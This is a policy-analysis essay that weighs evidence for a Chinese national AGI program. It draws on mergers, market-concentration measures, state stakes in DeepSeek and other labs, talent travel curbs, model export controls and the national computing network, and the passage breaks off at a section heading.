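On May 25, 2025, the chipmaker Hygon announced that it would absorb Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, in the largest planned merger in Chinese computing. The US had restricted sales of American technology to both companies since 2019, when it put them on its Entity List. Li writes in *Hygon–Sugon merger retools China's AI backbone with full-stack compute integration* that many observers saw the plan as part of Beijing's agenda to consolidate computing. Zhang (2025) notes in *Sugon and Hygon Announce Strategic Restructuring to Strengthen China's IT Industry Leadership*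 that the merger was the first since China introduced new restructuring rules for listed companies in May 2025.

Sugon had incubated Hygon and was already its largest shareholder before the proposed merger, with 27.96 percent (Zhang 2025, *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal*). An investment arm of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute owned part of Sugon, which gave the state a way to exert influence. Sugon's shareholders were to receive 0.5525 Hygon shares for each Sugon share, which valued Sugon at about 116 billion yuan ($16 billion).

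Hygon abandoned the deal in December 2025, citing major changes in market conditions and the complexity of the merger, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025). Share swaps are vulnerable to market changes because an exchange ratio that looks fair in June can look unfair to one side by December if the two share prices move apart. TrendForce's *China A-Share Firms Reportedly Scrap 20+ M&A Deals in Nov–Dec* (2025) describes a wave of canceled deals, including chip design company VeriSilicon's purchase of Nuclei. Caixin (2025) attributes the failures in the chip sector to volatile markets and a growing gap between what listed buyers would pay and what private owners wanted.

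This outcome suggests that Beijing did not firmly order the merger. A government that badly wanted one computing champion could have pressed Sugon's state shareholder, changed the terms or found a different structure. Officials may well have liked the idea without insisting on it, which would make the merger ordinary industrial policy. Even a completed merger would have been weak evidence of a national AGI program. Hygon designs chips and Sugon builds machines that use them, so combining them would not have stopped any rival lab from training a model.

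### Measuring concentration

Single mergers can mislead, and it helps to have a number for the whole field. The Herfindahl index, which competition regulators use, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If six labs have equal shares of 16.67 percent, the index is 6 × 16.67², or about 1,667. If one lab has 50 percent and five have 10 percent each, the index is 50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000. If a single lab has everything, it is 10,000. Counting the labs would not distinguish the first two cases, since both have six. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal labs that would be just as concentrated, which is 6 in the first case and about 3.3 in the second.

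When labs with shares of *a* and *b* percent merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. In the unequal example, a merger of two small labs adds 200 points, while the leader's purchase of one small lab adds 1,000. An exit like 01.AI's hardly changes the index, which would rise by 40 if a lab with 1 percent of the country's training compute handed it all to one with 20 percent.

The result depends on what the shares measure. Shares of customers are fairly easy to find. ByteDance led the Chinese market for selling model access to businesses in the first half of 2025, with 37.5 percent, according to Caixin (2025). But the whole market was worth only 1.29 billion yuan, while Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan in AI in a single quarter of 2026, by Huxiu's figures. Sales are therefore a poor guide to who can afford a frontier training run. Customers can also use a product whose maker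 no longer trains large models, as 01.AI's do. If a state gave one lab most of the country's chips, shares of training compute would show the transfer, but every chatbot's share of users might stay the same.

Those shares are hard to obtain. Labs rarely publish how many chips they use, and labs that rent chips don't appear in lists of chip owners. Cloud companies keep their customers' usage confidential. Investment figures such as Tencent's and Alibaba's combine spending on chips and buildings, and the companies may use the chips to train models, answer users' questions or serve another lab. Companies that obtained export-controlled chips through intermediaries have another reason not to disclose what they have.

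An observer can roughly estimate the computation used to train a published model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model that activates 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Headlines usually give the total number of parameters, which would make the estimate much too high, because most large models now use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Estimates from published models leave out failed runs, experiments and any model that a lab keeps secret.

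The index can also understate concentration when the state secretly directs labs that remain separate companies. If the state directed three of six equal labs, an index calculated by company would stay at 1,667, but treating those three as one block with a 50 percent share would raise it to 3,333.

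## Judging state shareholdings in AI labs

A lab that raises a large sum in China can hardly avoid state money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital tracked in the country's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth have both retreated. Having a state shareholder is therefore even weaker evidence of a national AGI program than in the earlier illustration. If a lab would have a state shareholder in 95 percent of worlds with a program and 90 percent of worlds without one, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.06. (The 90 percent is only illustrative here, because the market data measure shares of capital, not shares of companies.) The terms of the shareholding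 can be much stronger evidence.

### Ways for a state to hold shares

A national fund invests for the central government, usually with a policy goal such as building up an industry. It can buy shares directly, and its contract with the company determines whether it gets voting rights or a board seat. A local government fund generally wants offices, jobs and tax revenue for its own city, and may ask a lab to open a subsidiary there.

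A state enterprise often invests in companies it also buys from or sells to. China Mobile runs a 26 billion yuan investment fund that has backed 58 companies. One of them, a quantum computing firm that already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, began joint research with China Mobile after the investment, according to the investment newsletter 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) (in Chinese). A shareholder like this can influence research through what it buys, even if it has no votes. A public pension fund is the least likely to try to influence research, because it has to earn returns for pensioners and often invests through outside managers, who then exercise any votes.

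A "golden share" is a small holding with special rights, such as a veto or the power to appoint a director. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Chinese authorities have mostly used golden shares to supervise what media and internet companies publish. A right to object to content would fail the control test, as would the rules on what chatbots may tell the public.

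### What to check, in order

The size of the stake comes first because it is the easiest to find. Under China's Company Law, two-thirds of the votes in a limited company are enough to change its articles, raise its capital or merge it. A shareholder with more than a third can therefore block these decisions alone, while one with 1 percent needs special rights to block anything. Many investors hold their shares through partnerships, so an observer has to trace each partnership back to its owners.

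The next check is whether the shares carry votes, since an investor can be entitled to a large part of a company's profits without having a say in running it. A board seat gives its holder early information and a chance to argue, though the other directors can outvote them. A veto is stronger but may cover only some decisions, so the state might be able to stop a sale to foreigners and still have no power over the next training run.

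The next check is whether the investment comes with conditions on chips or research. Requiring a lab to spend the money on Chinese chips would be ordinary industrial policy, but requiring it to train a particular model or hand over a cluster would be direct evidence of control. The last check is whether rival labs receive money from the same investors. Private Chinese companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements, so until a company lists its shares, information about board seats, vetoes and conditions usually comes from leaks.

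### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in a funding round in June 2026. The largest investor was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The internet company Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Observers had expected the Big Fund, the state's semiconductor fund, to lead the round.

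Nearly all the outside investors joined a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which bought about 8.52 percent of DeepSeek. In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply the money and the general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares. Chengli's general partner is a company that Liang owns 99 percent of. As a limited partner, Tencent therefore has a claim on DeepSeek's profits, but Liang controls how the partnership votes its shares.

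The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which bought its shares directly. Registration records put its stake at about 0.28 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) (in Chinese). DeepSeek never announced a price for the round, but a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, had put money into one of the funds that took part and had to tell its own shareholders. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that this fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent. The price of the state's stake follows in two steps:

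2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 ≈ 350.88 billion yuan (value of the whole company)

350.88 billion × 0.0028 ≈ 0.98 billion yuan (value of the state fund's stake)

The valuation is approximate because the filing did not specify what kind of shares the fund had bought. One of Jiang's sources gave a valuation of 400 billion yuan, which would make the state fund's stake worth 1.12 billion. Another company's filing reports an investment of 750 million yuan for about 0.21 percent, which implies a valuation of 357 billion, similar to the estimate here. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026, in Chinese) also supports the estimate, with a figure of about 980 million yuan for the state fund's stake. The national AI fund thus supplied just under 2 percent of the money in the round.

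The AI fund reportedly got better terms than investors who paid ten times as much. An opinion column, 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) (in Chinese), cites The Information as reporting that the other outside investors received no votes or board seats and could not sell for five years, while the AI fund kept its votes and was exempt from the selling restriction. The column also gives Liang 100 percent of the votes, which can't be exactly right if the fund has any. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms, according to the column.

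With 0.28 percent of the votes, the fund can't pass or block anything. But it can inspect the company's accounts and the minutes of shareholder meetings, a right Chinese law gives even the smallest direct shareholder of a limited company. Tencent doesn't automatically have that right because it is only a partner in the partnership.

### The October round and who controls DeepSeek

The second round was twice as large. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion (nearly $16 billion) at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (in Chinese). State investors supplied about 27 percent of it, compared with 2 percent in June, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) (in Chinese), which relays reporting by The Information. The state investors' share was therefore about 28.5 billion yuan, about 29 times what the AI fund contributed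 in June.

The larger sum bought no more control. The 31 outside investors joined a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek and has the same general partner as the first. 郑 reports that the general partner's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent when the investors joined, but that it still makes the partnership's decisions. Liang is using the principle of a golden share in reverse, because a negligible holding with special rights keeps the state and the other investors from voting.

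China Mobile and China Telecom, which also own large data centers, are among the 31. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026, in Chinese) gives each investor's share of the partnership: 9.5653 percent for Tencent, 7.6522 percent for China Mobile and 2.8696 percent for China Telecom. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so at the same price China Mobile would have paid about 8 billion and China Telecom about 3 billion. The partnership holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, and multiplying each investor's share by that figure gives its indirect stake in the company.

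| Investor | Estimated payment, both rounds (yuan) | Approximate stake after October | Votes in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion | 67.4% | His own and both partnerships' |
| Tencent | 20 billion | 4% | None |
| China Mobile | 8 billion | 1.3% | None |
| China Telecom | 3 billion | 0.5% | None |
| National AI fund | 0.98 billion | 0.23%, if it bought no more | Reportedly yes |

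Liang's 67.4 percent stake is an estimate from IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026, in Chinese). That is barely more than two-thirds, but he probably also controls the votes of the two partnerships, which hold about 24 percent between them. Together these would give him more than nine-tenths of the votes. On the public evidence, DeepSeek clearly fails the control test. No known term of either round gives the state a say in what the company trains.

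DeepSeek's handling of the October round also suggests that it was the stronger party. People close to the deal told 杨 that DeepSeek vetted its investors, turned away at least one that several fund managers wanted to bring in, and gave participants little information. Some investors asked for better terms and were told the terms were not negotiable. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. If Beijing had ordered state companies to take control of DeepSeek, an internal rule would probably not have stopped one of them, and the others would probably have asked for voting rights.

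The AI fund's stake may be larger than the table suggests. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan in the October round, and the new partnership accounts for only 3.439 million of that. The remaining 32,000 yuan represents about 0.16 percent of the company, worth roughly 1 billion yuan at the new valuation. The partnership was the only new shareholder, so an existing shareholder must have bought those shares. The AI fund is a plausible buyer because it already held shares directly and had spent a similar amount in June, but Liang or another existing owner could also have bought them. If the fund did, its stake is now about 0.39 percent, still far too little to block a decision.

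On November 24, DeepSeek registered another change of investors and new articles of association. IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) (in Chinese) reports both changes but gives no details. New articles could in principle create a golden share, but they could also be routine preparation for a stock market listing. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, a state-backed investor in the October round, for the listing, and aims to file its prospectus by the end of 2026, according to 刘. A prospectus should list any special shareholder rights, which would make it much better evidence than the leaks available so far.

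### State money in rival labs

DeepSeek accounts for only a small part of the national AI fund's work. The industry ministry, MIIT, and the Ministry of Finance set up the fund in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the third phase of the Big Fund. It will run for 13 years and can invest only in AI. On October 19, 2026, an MIIT official said that it had backed some good projects, but didn't name them. 战投观察 identified about 16 investments from company records and press reports, with disclosed payments of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund's money.

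At least two of the other recipients compete with DeepSeek for chips and researchers. The fund led a round at Moonshot that raised more than $3.5 billion, though its own contribution is not public. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund also agreed to invest 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling, the video-generation business of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. That is more than it paid for its DeepSeek shares in June. Liang has chosen not to work on video generation and told investors that DeepSeek only wanted to make its models more intelligent. A fund gathering resources for a single AGI effort would be unlikely to put more into video than into DeepSeek.

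The Kling agreement gives the fund redemption rights, which let an investor make a company buy back the investor's shares in agreed circumstances. Venture investors often ask for them in case a company fails to go public. They protect the fund's money but give the fund no power over Kling's research. CP Robot, a Thai-owned robotics company, also got redemption rights in the same deal.

Local governments help spread state money across rival labs, as Zhipu's funding shows. Chen lists Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies whose financing histories include state involvement. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Zhipu had taken money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. Hangzhou is also DeepSeek's home city, so its government has an interest in the success of both labs.

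This spread is good evidence that the state has not yet met the exclusivity test, because the money helps rival labs keep training. But it doesn't rule out a later change of course. The column in 虎嗅网 predicts that the AI fund will hold its DeepSeek shares for the long term and support consolidation, and an investor with shares in several labs would be well placed to propose a merger. The fund could not force one, however, because even if it spent its remaining 55 billion yuan or so on new DeepSeek shares at the October price, it would gain only about another 8 percent of the company.

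### Venture investor or channel for influence?

Most of this record is consistent with the state acting as an ordinary, though very large, venture investor. State bodies bought small stakes in many companies at the same price as private investors, and mostly accepted the founder's terms. They can also expect to sell those stakes. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the Ministry of Finance set up in 2017, has backed 100 companies, and 36 of its investments have led to stock market listings, by 战投观察's count. Even the AI fund's exemption from the five-year restriction at DeepSeek can be read this way, because a fund planning to steer a company for a decade would have little need for the right to sell early.

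Small stakes may also understate the state's influence. The AI fund was the only outside investor in DeepSeek's first round to hold shares directly, with votes and a legal right to information. The column in 虎嗅网 interprets this as DeepSeek leaving room for the state to be involved in its computing power, although it cites no term of the deal that mentions computing. The ministries behind the fund also have other powers over the company. DeepSeek has just added telecom services to its registered business, for which it will need licenses, and its listing needs a state regulator's approval. With that backing, the fund's suggestions could carry far more weight than its 0.28 percent of the votes.

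Ownership figures can also miss state money. Chen describes public capital passing through national funds, local investment companies, state enterprises and privately managed funds. In the October round, some companies had to invest through a private fund, which in turn invested in the partnership that bought DeepSeek's shares. A count of state investors might miss a state enterprise that invested indirectly like this, so the 27 percent could be too low.

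A small shareholder can have informal influence, but that doesn't make the state's stake in DeepSeek much better evidence of a program, because Beijing could license DeepSeek, delay its listing or telephone its founder before it owned any shares. The stake gives the state some more information and an easy way to start a conversation. If the state were using the stake to direct research, the effects should eventually show up in DeepSeek's behavior. For example, DeepSeek might, without a commercial reason, drop a planned model or give up part of its computing to another lab.

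### What the US House report claims

American politicians have drawn much stronger conclusions from the same kind of support. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the foreword, they write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing, while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. The report also concludes that China's release of such models is a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on them.

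The report's purpose was adversarial from the start. When the investigation began in April, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already described Chinese models as a source of risk. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the results, is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The report's recommendations include building an American alternative. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the investigators relied partly on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check, and on information from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. Those companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but they are unlikely to know who directs the labs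 that train them.

The claim about state shareholders is accurate, since DeepSeek and several of its rivals have them. But state investors supplied only about 19 percent of the money in DeepSeek's two rounds, so private investors, including Liang, bear most of any losses. The foreword published by the House Committee on Homeland Security makes the stronger claim that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". In DeepSeek's case, the known voting arrangements suggest otherwise.

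Even if the committees are right about the subsidies, they describe a policy of keeping several competing labs in business and spreading their models abroad. A state that wanted one lab to have priority access to the country's chips would have little reason to cover the losses of that lab's rivals or to let them give away their best models.

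## Judging "national team" titles and controls on researchers and models

Beijing can favor or restrict a lab without owning any of it. It has named some companies to an AI "national team", and it can stop researchers, technology and whole companies from leaving the country. The titles carry much less power than the restrictions, though they sound more like a national AGI program.

### The national team of 2017

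In November 2017, four months after the State Council published its national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to run "open innovation platforms", each in one field. Baidu was assigned self-driving cars, Alibaba's cloud business city management, Tencent medical imaging, and iFlytek voice technology. The press soon called them the AI national team. The ministry added SenseTime, which makes image-recognition software, in 2018 and ten more companies in August 2019, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision.

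A company with the "national team" title had to open some of its software, data and computing to smaller firms and researchers in its field, largely at its own expense. In return it got prestige and some access to officials. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2019 that the title gave companies a privileged position in setting national technical standards. He wrote that officials also meant it to reassure the companies that state-owned enterprises would not compete with them.

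That reassurance may have limited competition from state enterprises, but private companies still competed in the fields the ministry had assigned. Startups such as Pony.ai kept developing self-driving cars in competition with Baidu. By 2019, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision all held titles for analyzing images or video, in fields whose names were hard to tell apart.

The list also turned out to be a poor guide to who would train frontier models. General-purpose language models were not among its fields. ByteDance and Zhipu were not on the 2019 list, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not exist yet. Tencent's title in medical imaging did not require it to train a large language model or prevent it from doing so.

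A national-team title therefore passes none of the four tests. The label is also applied more loosely now, including to state companies such as China National Data Group. A new title would deserve more attention if it came with reserved chips or an obligation to train a particular model.

### Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and data analysis with little human help. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its workforce in China before Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal had fully complied with the law.

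The order is certain because the NDRC published it, but the founders' treatment is less certain. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that the NDRC summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March, questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. According to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), the foreign ministry said it had no information about this, which is not quite a denial.

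Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021. He argues that regulators focused on where the technology, data and engineers had come from rather than on the Singapore headquarters, and suggests that they wanted to keep all three from a large American competitor. The NDRC has not explained its decision, so this is an informed guess about motives, but it fits the timing and the target.

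What happened to Manus after the ban is better evidence about a possible national program than the ban itself. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the company resumed independent operations under its founding team. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with participation from Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) adds that Manus is reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily.

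Beijing had a lot of leverage over Manus that spring. If it had been gathering AI companies into one effort, it could have let the founders carry on only if they sold to a state buyer or merged with a Chinese lab. No such condition is publicly known, and China now has one more independent company competing for engineers. The case shows that the state can veto a change of owner, which is much less than the control test requires, and on exclusivity it is slight evidence against a program. It would be weak evidence about frontier training anyway, because part of Manus's strength is getting several existing models to work together.

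### Travel approvals for AI staff

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Under the restrictions, staff who do advanced AI work and whom the state considers strategically important need official approval before going abroad. Such controls were new for private firms, but China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies, as 吳 (2026) points out in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (in Chinese).

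By late September, the travel restrictions also covered well-known startup founders and the heads of strategically important AI companies, according to a second Bloomberg report summarized in Ukrainian by the news site InternetUA (2026). Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel, even for short trips, and officials plan to add more people over time.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. No agency has published a list of the people covered, and outsiders don't know whether there are fifty or several thousand. State Council rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules make the reports more believable, but banning someone whom officials regard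 as a danger is different from requiring a valued engineer to get approval for every trip. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the outside world would learn how China applies the rules only once there were cases.

If an official stops a DeepSeek researcher from attending a conference abroad, the researcher still has the same manager and experiments, and DeepSeek still decides what to train. The diversion test would require another lab, such as Alibaba, to lose people to DeepSeek, and a travel restriction doesn't cause that. A government would want to protect what its best engineers know and keep models in the country whether it was running one lab or watching ten compete.

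The approvals could still make a later program easier to set up, because a researcher who can't leave has less power to refuse a transfer. But they could also drive people away. Bloomberg's September report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating, which would be a concern for a state that planned to depend on them for years.

### Limits on foreign access to models

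In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry held talks with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story with three unnamed sources, lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the participants. NDRC officials also attended. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. According to one source, officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense and restricting who may fund AI startups. The scope of the limits was not settled, and they might have applied only to future models.

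At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed one of the stricter options, a tiered system in which developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models to the public, or could offer them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court had published a summary.

The draft rules that followed on October 16 were much milder. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalog of banned and restricted technology exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. Other "important" models would need an export license.

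Foreigners could keep using even the restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, which let other software use a model. In published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry explained that the controls apply when the technology itself moves abroad, such as when a company installs a restricted model for a customer overseas. A license would be almost automatic for companies that release a model openly, do joint research with foreign resources or have their chips made abroad. Technology already public through open releases or papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

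Public comment closed on November 15, and the ministries had apparently not issued final rules by early December, but one part has been binding since October 16. The ministries' announcement, 商务部 (2026) (in Chinese), requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if the technology's owner or controller is about to become a foreign entity, a condition that closely matches the Manus deal. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form covers the recipient, the country, the intended use and the approximate price.

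According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for both open release and overseas licensing within a week. The account is semi-official and has an interest in reassuring foreign users. Still, it would be strange to advertise open releases from two labs that the state was about to close off.

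The October draft is much firmer evidence than the July report because it is an official text, but it fails the control test, as China's chatbot rules do. Its ban on exporting models trained on sensitive national data comes closest to what a closed program would need. The ban would probably cover a secret state model, but it would probably also cover a model that an ordinary contractor had built for one ministry. The near-automatic licenses for joint research are evidence against a closed program, because a government about to seal off its best labs would have little reason to offer them.

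### Why Beijing might want these controls

Fear of poaching explains the Manus order best. Meta was buying the team along with the product, and Bloomberg reported in September that the purchase increased officials' worries about losing key technology and talent. Fear of leaks explains more of the travel rules, including their extension to families and chip executives, because an engineer who doesn't plan to emigrate can still give away a training method at a conference.

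China is plausibly imitating the United States on controls over models. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals, and the Chinese talks took place in the weeks around that order. The Manus decision in April and the travel approvals reported in May came before the order, so it can't have inspired them. Older American measures may have influenced the Manus decision. An analyst quoted by Associated Press compared it to American export controls and investment curbs, and Zhou finds China's review of foreign takeovers broadly similar in function to the American one.

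These measures are only weak evidence of a closed program, because the other motives explain them almost as well as preparation for one would. Suppose, for illustration, that travel approvals would appear in 90 percent of worlds with a program and 70 percent of worlds without one. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.29, and an observer who had put the probability of a program at 5 percent would raise it to 6.3 percent.

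One worry, the loss of technology to the United States, probably explains much of the Manus order, the travel approvals and the export draft, so the observer should not count them as three independent signs. If they were independent and had the same ratio, multiplying the three ratios would give 2.1 and raise the observer's estimate to about 10 percent. Because they overlap, the estimate should stay closer to 6 percent than to 10.

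### Reassignment and publication silence

The explanations imply different changes inside the labs. A government afraid of poaching or leaks wants researchers to stay where they are, and one that copies American rules wants to decide who may use a finished model. Only a closed program needs people from rival labs to work on the same model. The clearest further sign of such a program would therefore be if senior researchers from, say, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were assigned to one project within a few months.

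A state assignment would send researchers to the same place at about the same time, whereas ordinary hiring, which can look similar to outsiders, scatters them. Assigned researchers might not even resign, since an employer can lend staff to a project while keeping them on its payroll, so employment records could miss the move. It might still show if people from rival labs started appearing together on papers and patents, or if a lab's usual team leaders were suddenly absent from its new releases.

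So far, AI researchers are still leaving large companies to start their own. For one week in October, Peng lists a former core engineer on Tencent's main language model who was raising money for his own startup, and a $200 million AI lab founded by a former ByteDance intern. A state assigning researchers to one project would probably have tried to keep the Tencent engineer for it, although a few departures can't rule out a small project that outsiders haven't noticed.

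A joint halt in publication would be the other informative step. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, which had been among the most exciting subjects in physics. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but physicists had voluntarily begun withholding papers in 1940 because they feared helping Germany, about two years before the US Army took charge of the bomb project. A halt in publication can therefore begin before any central program exists.

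One lab going quiet is weak evidence of a national program, because AI companies now often stop publishing for commercial reasons. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety. The evidence would be stronger if several Chinese rivals stopped releasing models and papers within a few weeks of each other while still buying chips and hiring. Even then, an observer would have to rule out a new export rule that applied to all of them. That explanation would be less likely if the October draft became final in its present form, since the draft makes open release easy.

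DeepSeek's and MiniMax's registrations, and the new models that MiniMax and Meituan released in November and December, show that labs had not generally gone silent. Labs could keep publishing weaker models as cover while they worked together on a better one. That would be hard to sustain for long, because several competitors' public models would start to fall behind what their known chips and staff should produce, all at about the same time.

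## Judging whether China's national computing network pools chips or schedules jobs

A joint model would need many chips as well as researchers, and China is already linking its data centers into a national computing power network. Gizmodo (2025) described one part of this effort as letting the country's top computing centers "operate as a unified system". If that were right, the state would already have the equipment for a national AGI program, even if every lab were still independent.

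Linking data centers can mean three things. With visibility, an operator knows how many chips each center has and how busy they are. With scheduling, the operator can also send separate jobs to whichever center has room. With aggregation, chips in several centers work on one training run at the same time. Only aggregation would let the state train a frontier model on scattered chips. By the summer of 2026 China had a good deal of visibility and some scheduling, but the only long-distance aggregation it had described in any detail was a test with a few dozen chips.

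### From "East Data, West Computing" to the "six networks"

The network grew out of "East Data, West Computing", a government project launched in 2022 to move data centers from crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheap renewable power. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) lists eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Qingyang, in the northwestern province of Gansu, had no large server halls when Beijing approved it as a hub in 2021, but by the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 petaflops of capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). One petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second.

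Early policy on scheduling was tentative. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), signed by five other bodies, told officials to "explore" ways of scheduling computing jobs together and to encourage "all parties" to try building platforms for it. A second plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) (in Chinese), called for the leading computing companies to connect their "public" computing resources by 2026 and for nearly all public computing in the country to follow common connection standards by 2028. "Public" appears to mean capacity that outsiders can rent, which would exclude a cluster that a company built to train its own models. The plan describes the work as led by the market and promoted by the government.

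Two measures from 2026 also run to 2028, and both concern small companies. In April MIIT began a campaign for computing "banks" and "supermarkets" where smaller firms can buy computing cheaply, according to *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs* (Cheng, 2026). In June MIIT and six other departments issued a three-year plan for internet platform companies. The plan tells them to share computing power, as a scheduling policy might, but MIIT's explanation of it, *充分激发平台经济发展创造力* (2026) (in Chinese), lists targets such as 100 pilot projects for opening up platform resources and none for connecting clusters or dispatching jobs. Zhou Yuan, reporting for Xinhua, writes that the plan also encourages platform companies to do more work on general-purpose large models. That is slight evidence against exclusivity, since a state closing down rival efforts would be unlikely to urge a whole class of companies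 to start or expand them.

The official investment figure is a forecast of mostly corporate spending, not a government budget. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mainly from companies. That averages 800 billion yuan a year. Alibaba's commitment of 380 billion yuan over three years works out to about a sixth of that annual amount. Computing is also only one of "six networks" in an investment drive meant to raise domestic demand. State broadcaster CGTN puts expected investment over the same five years at more than 6 trillion yuan for water, more than 5 trillion for the power grid and about 5 trillion for underground pipes.

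### What happens to a job

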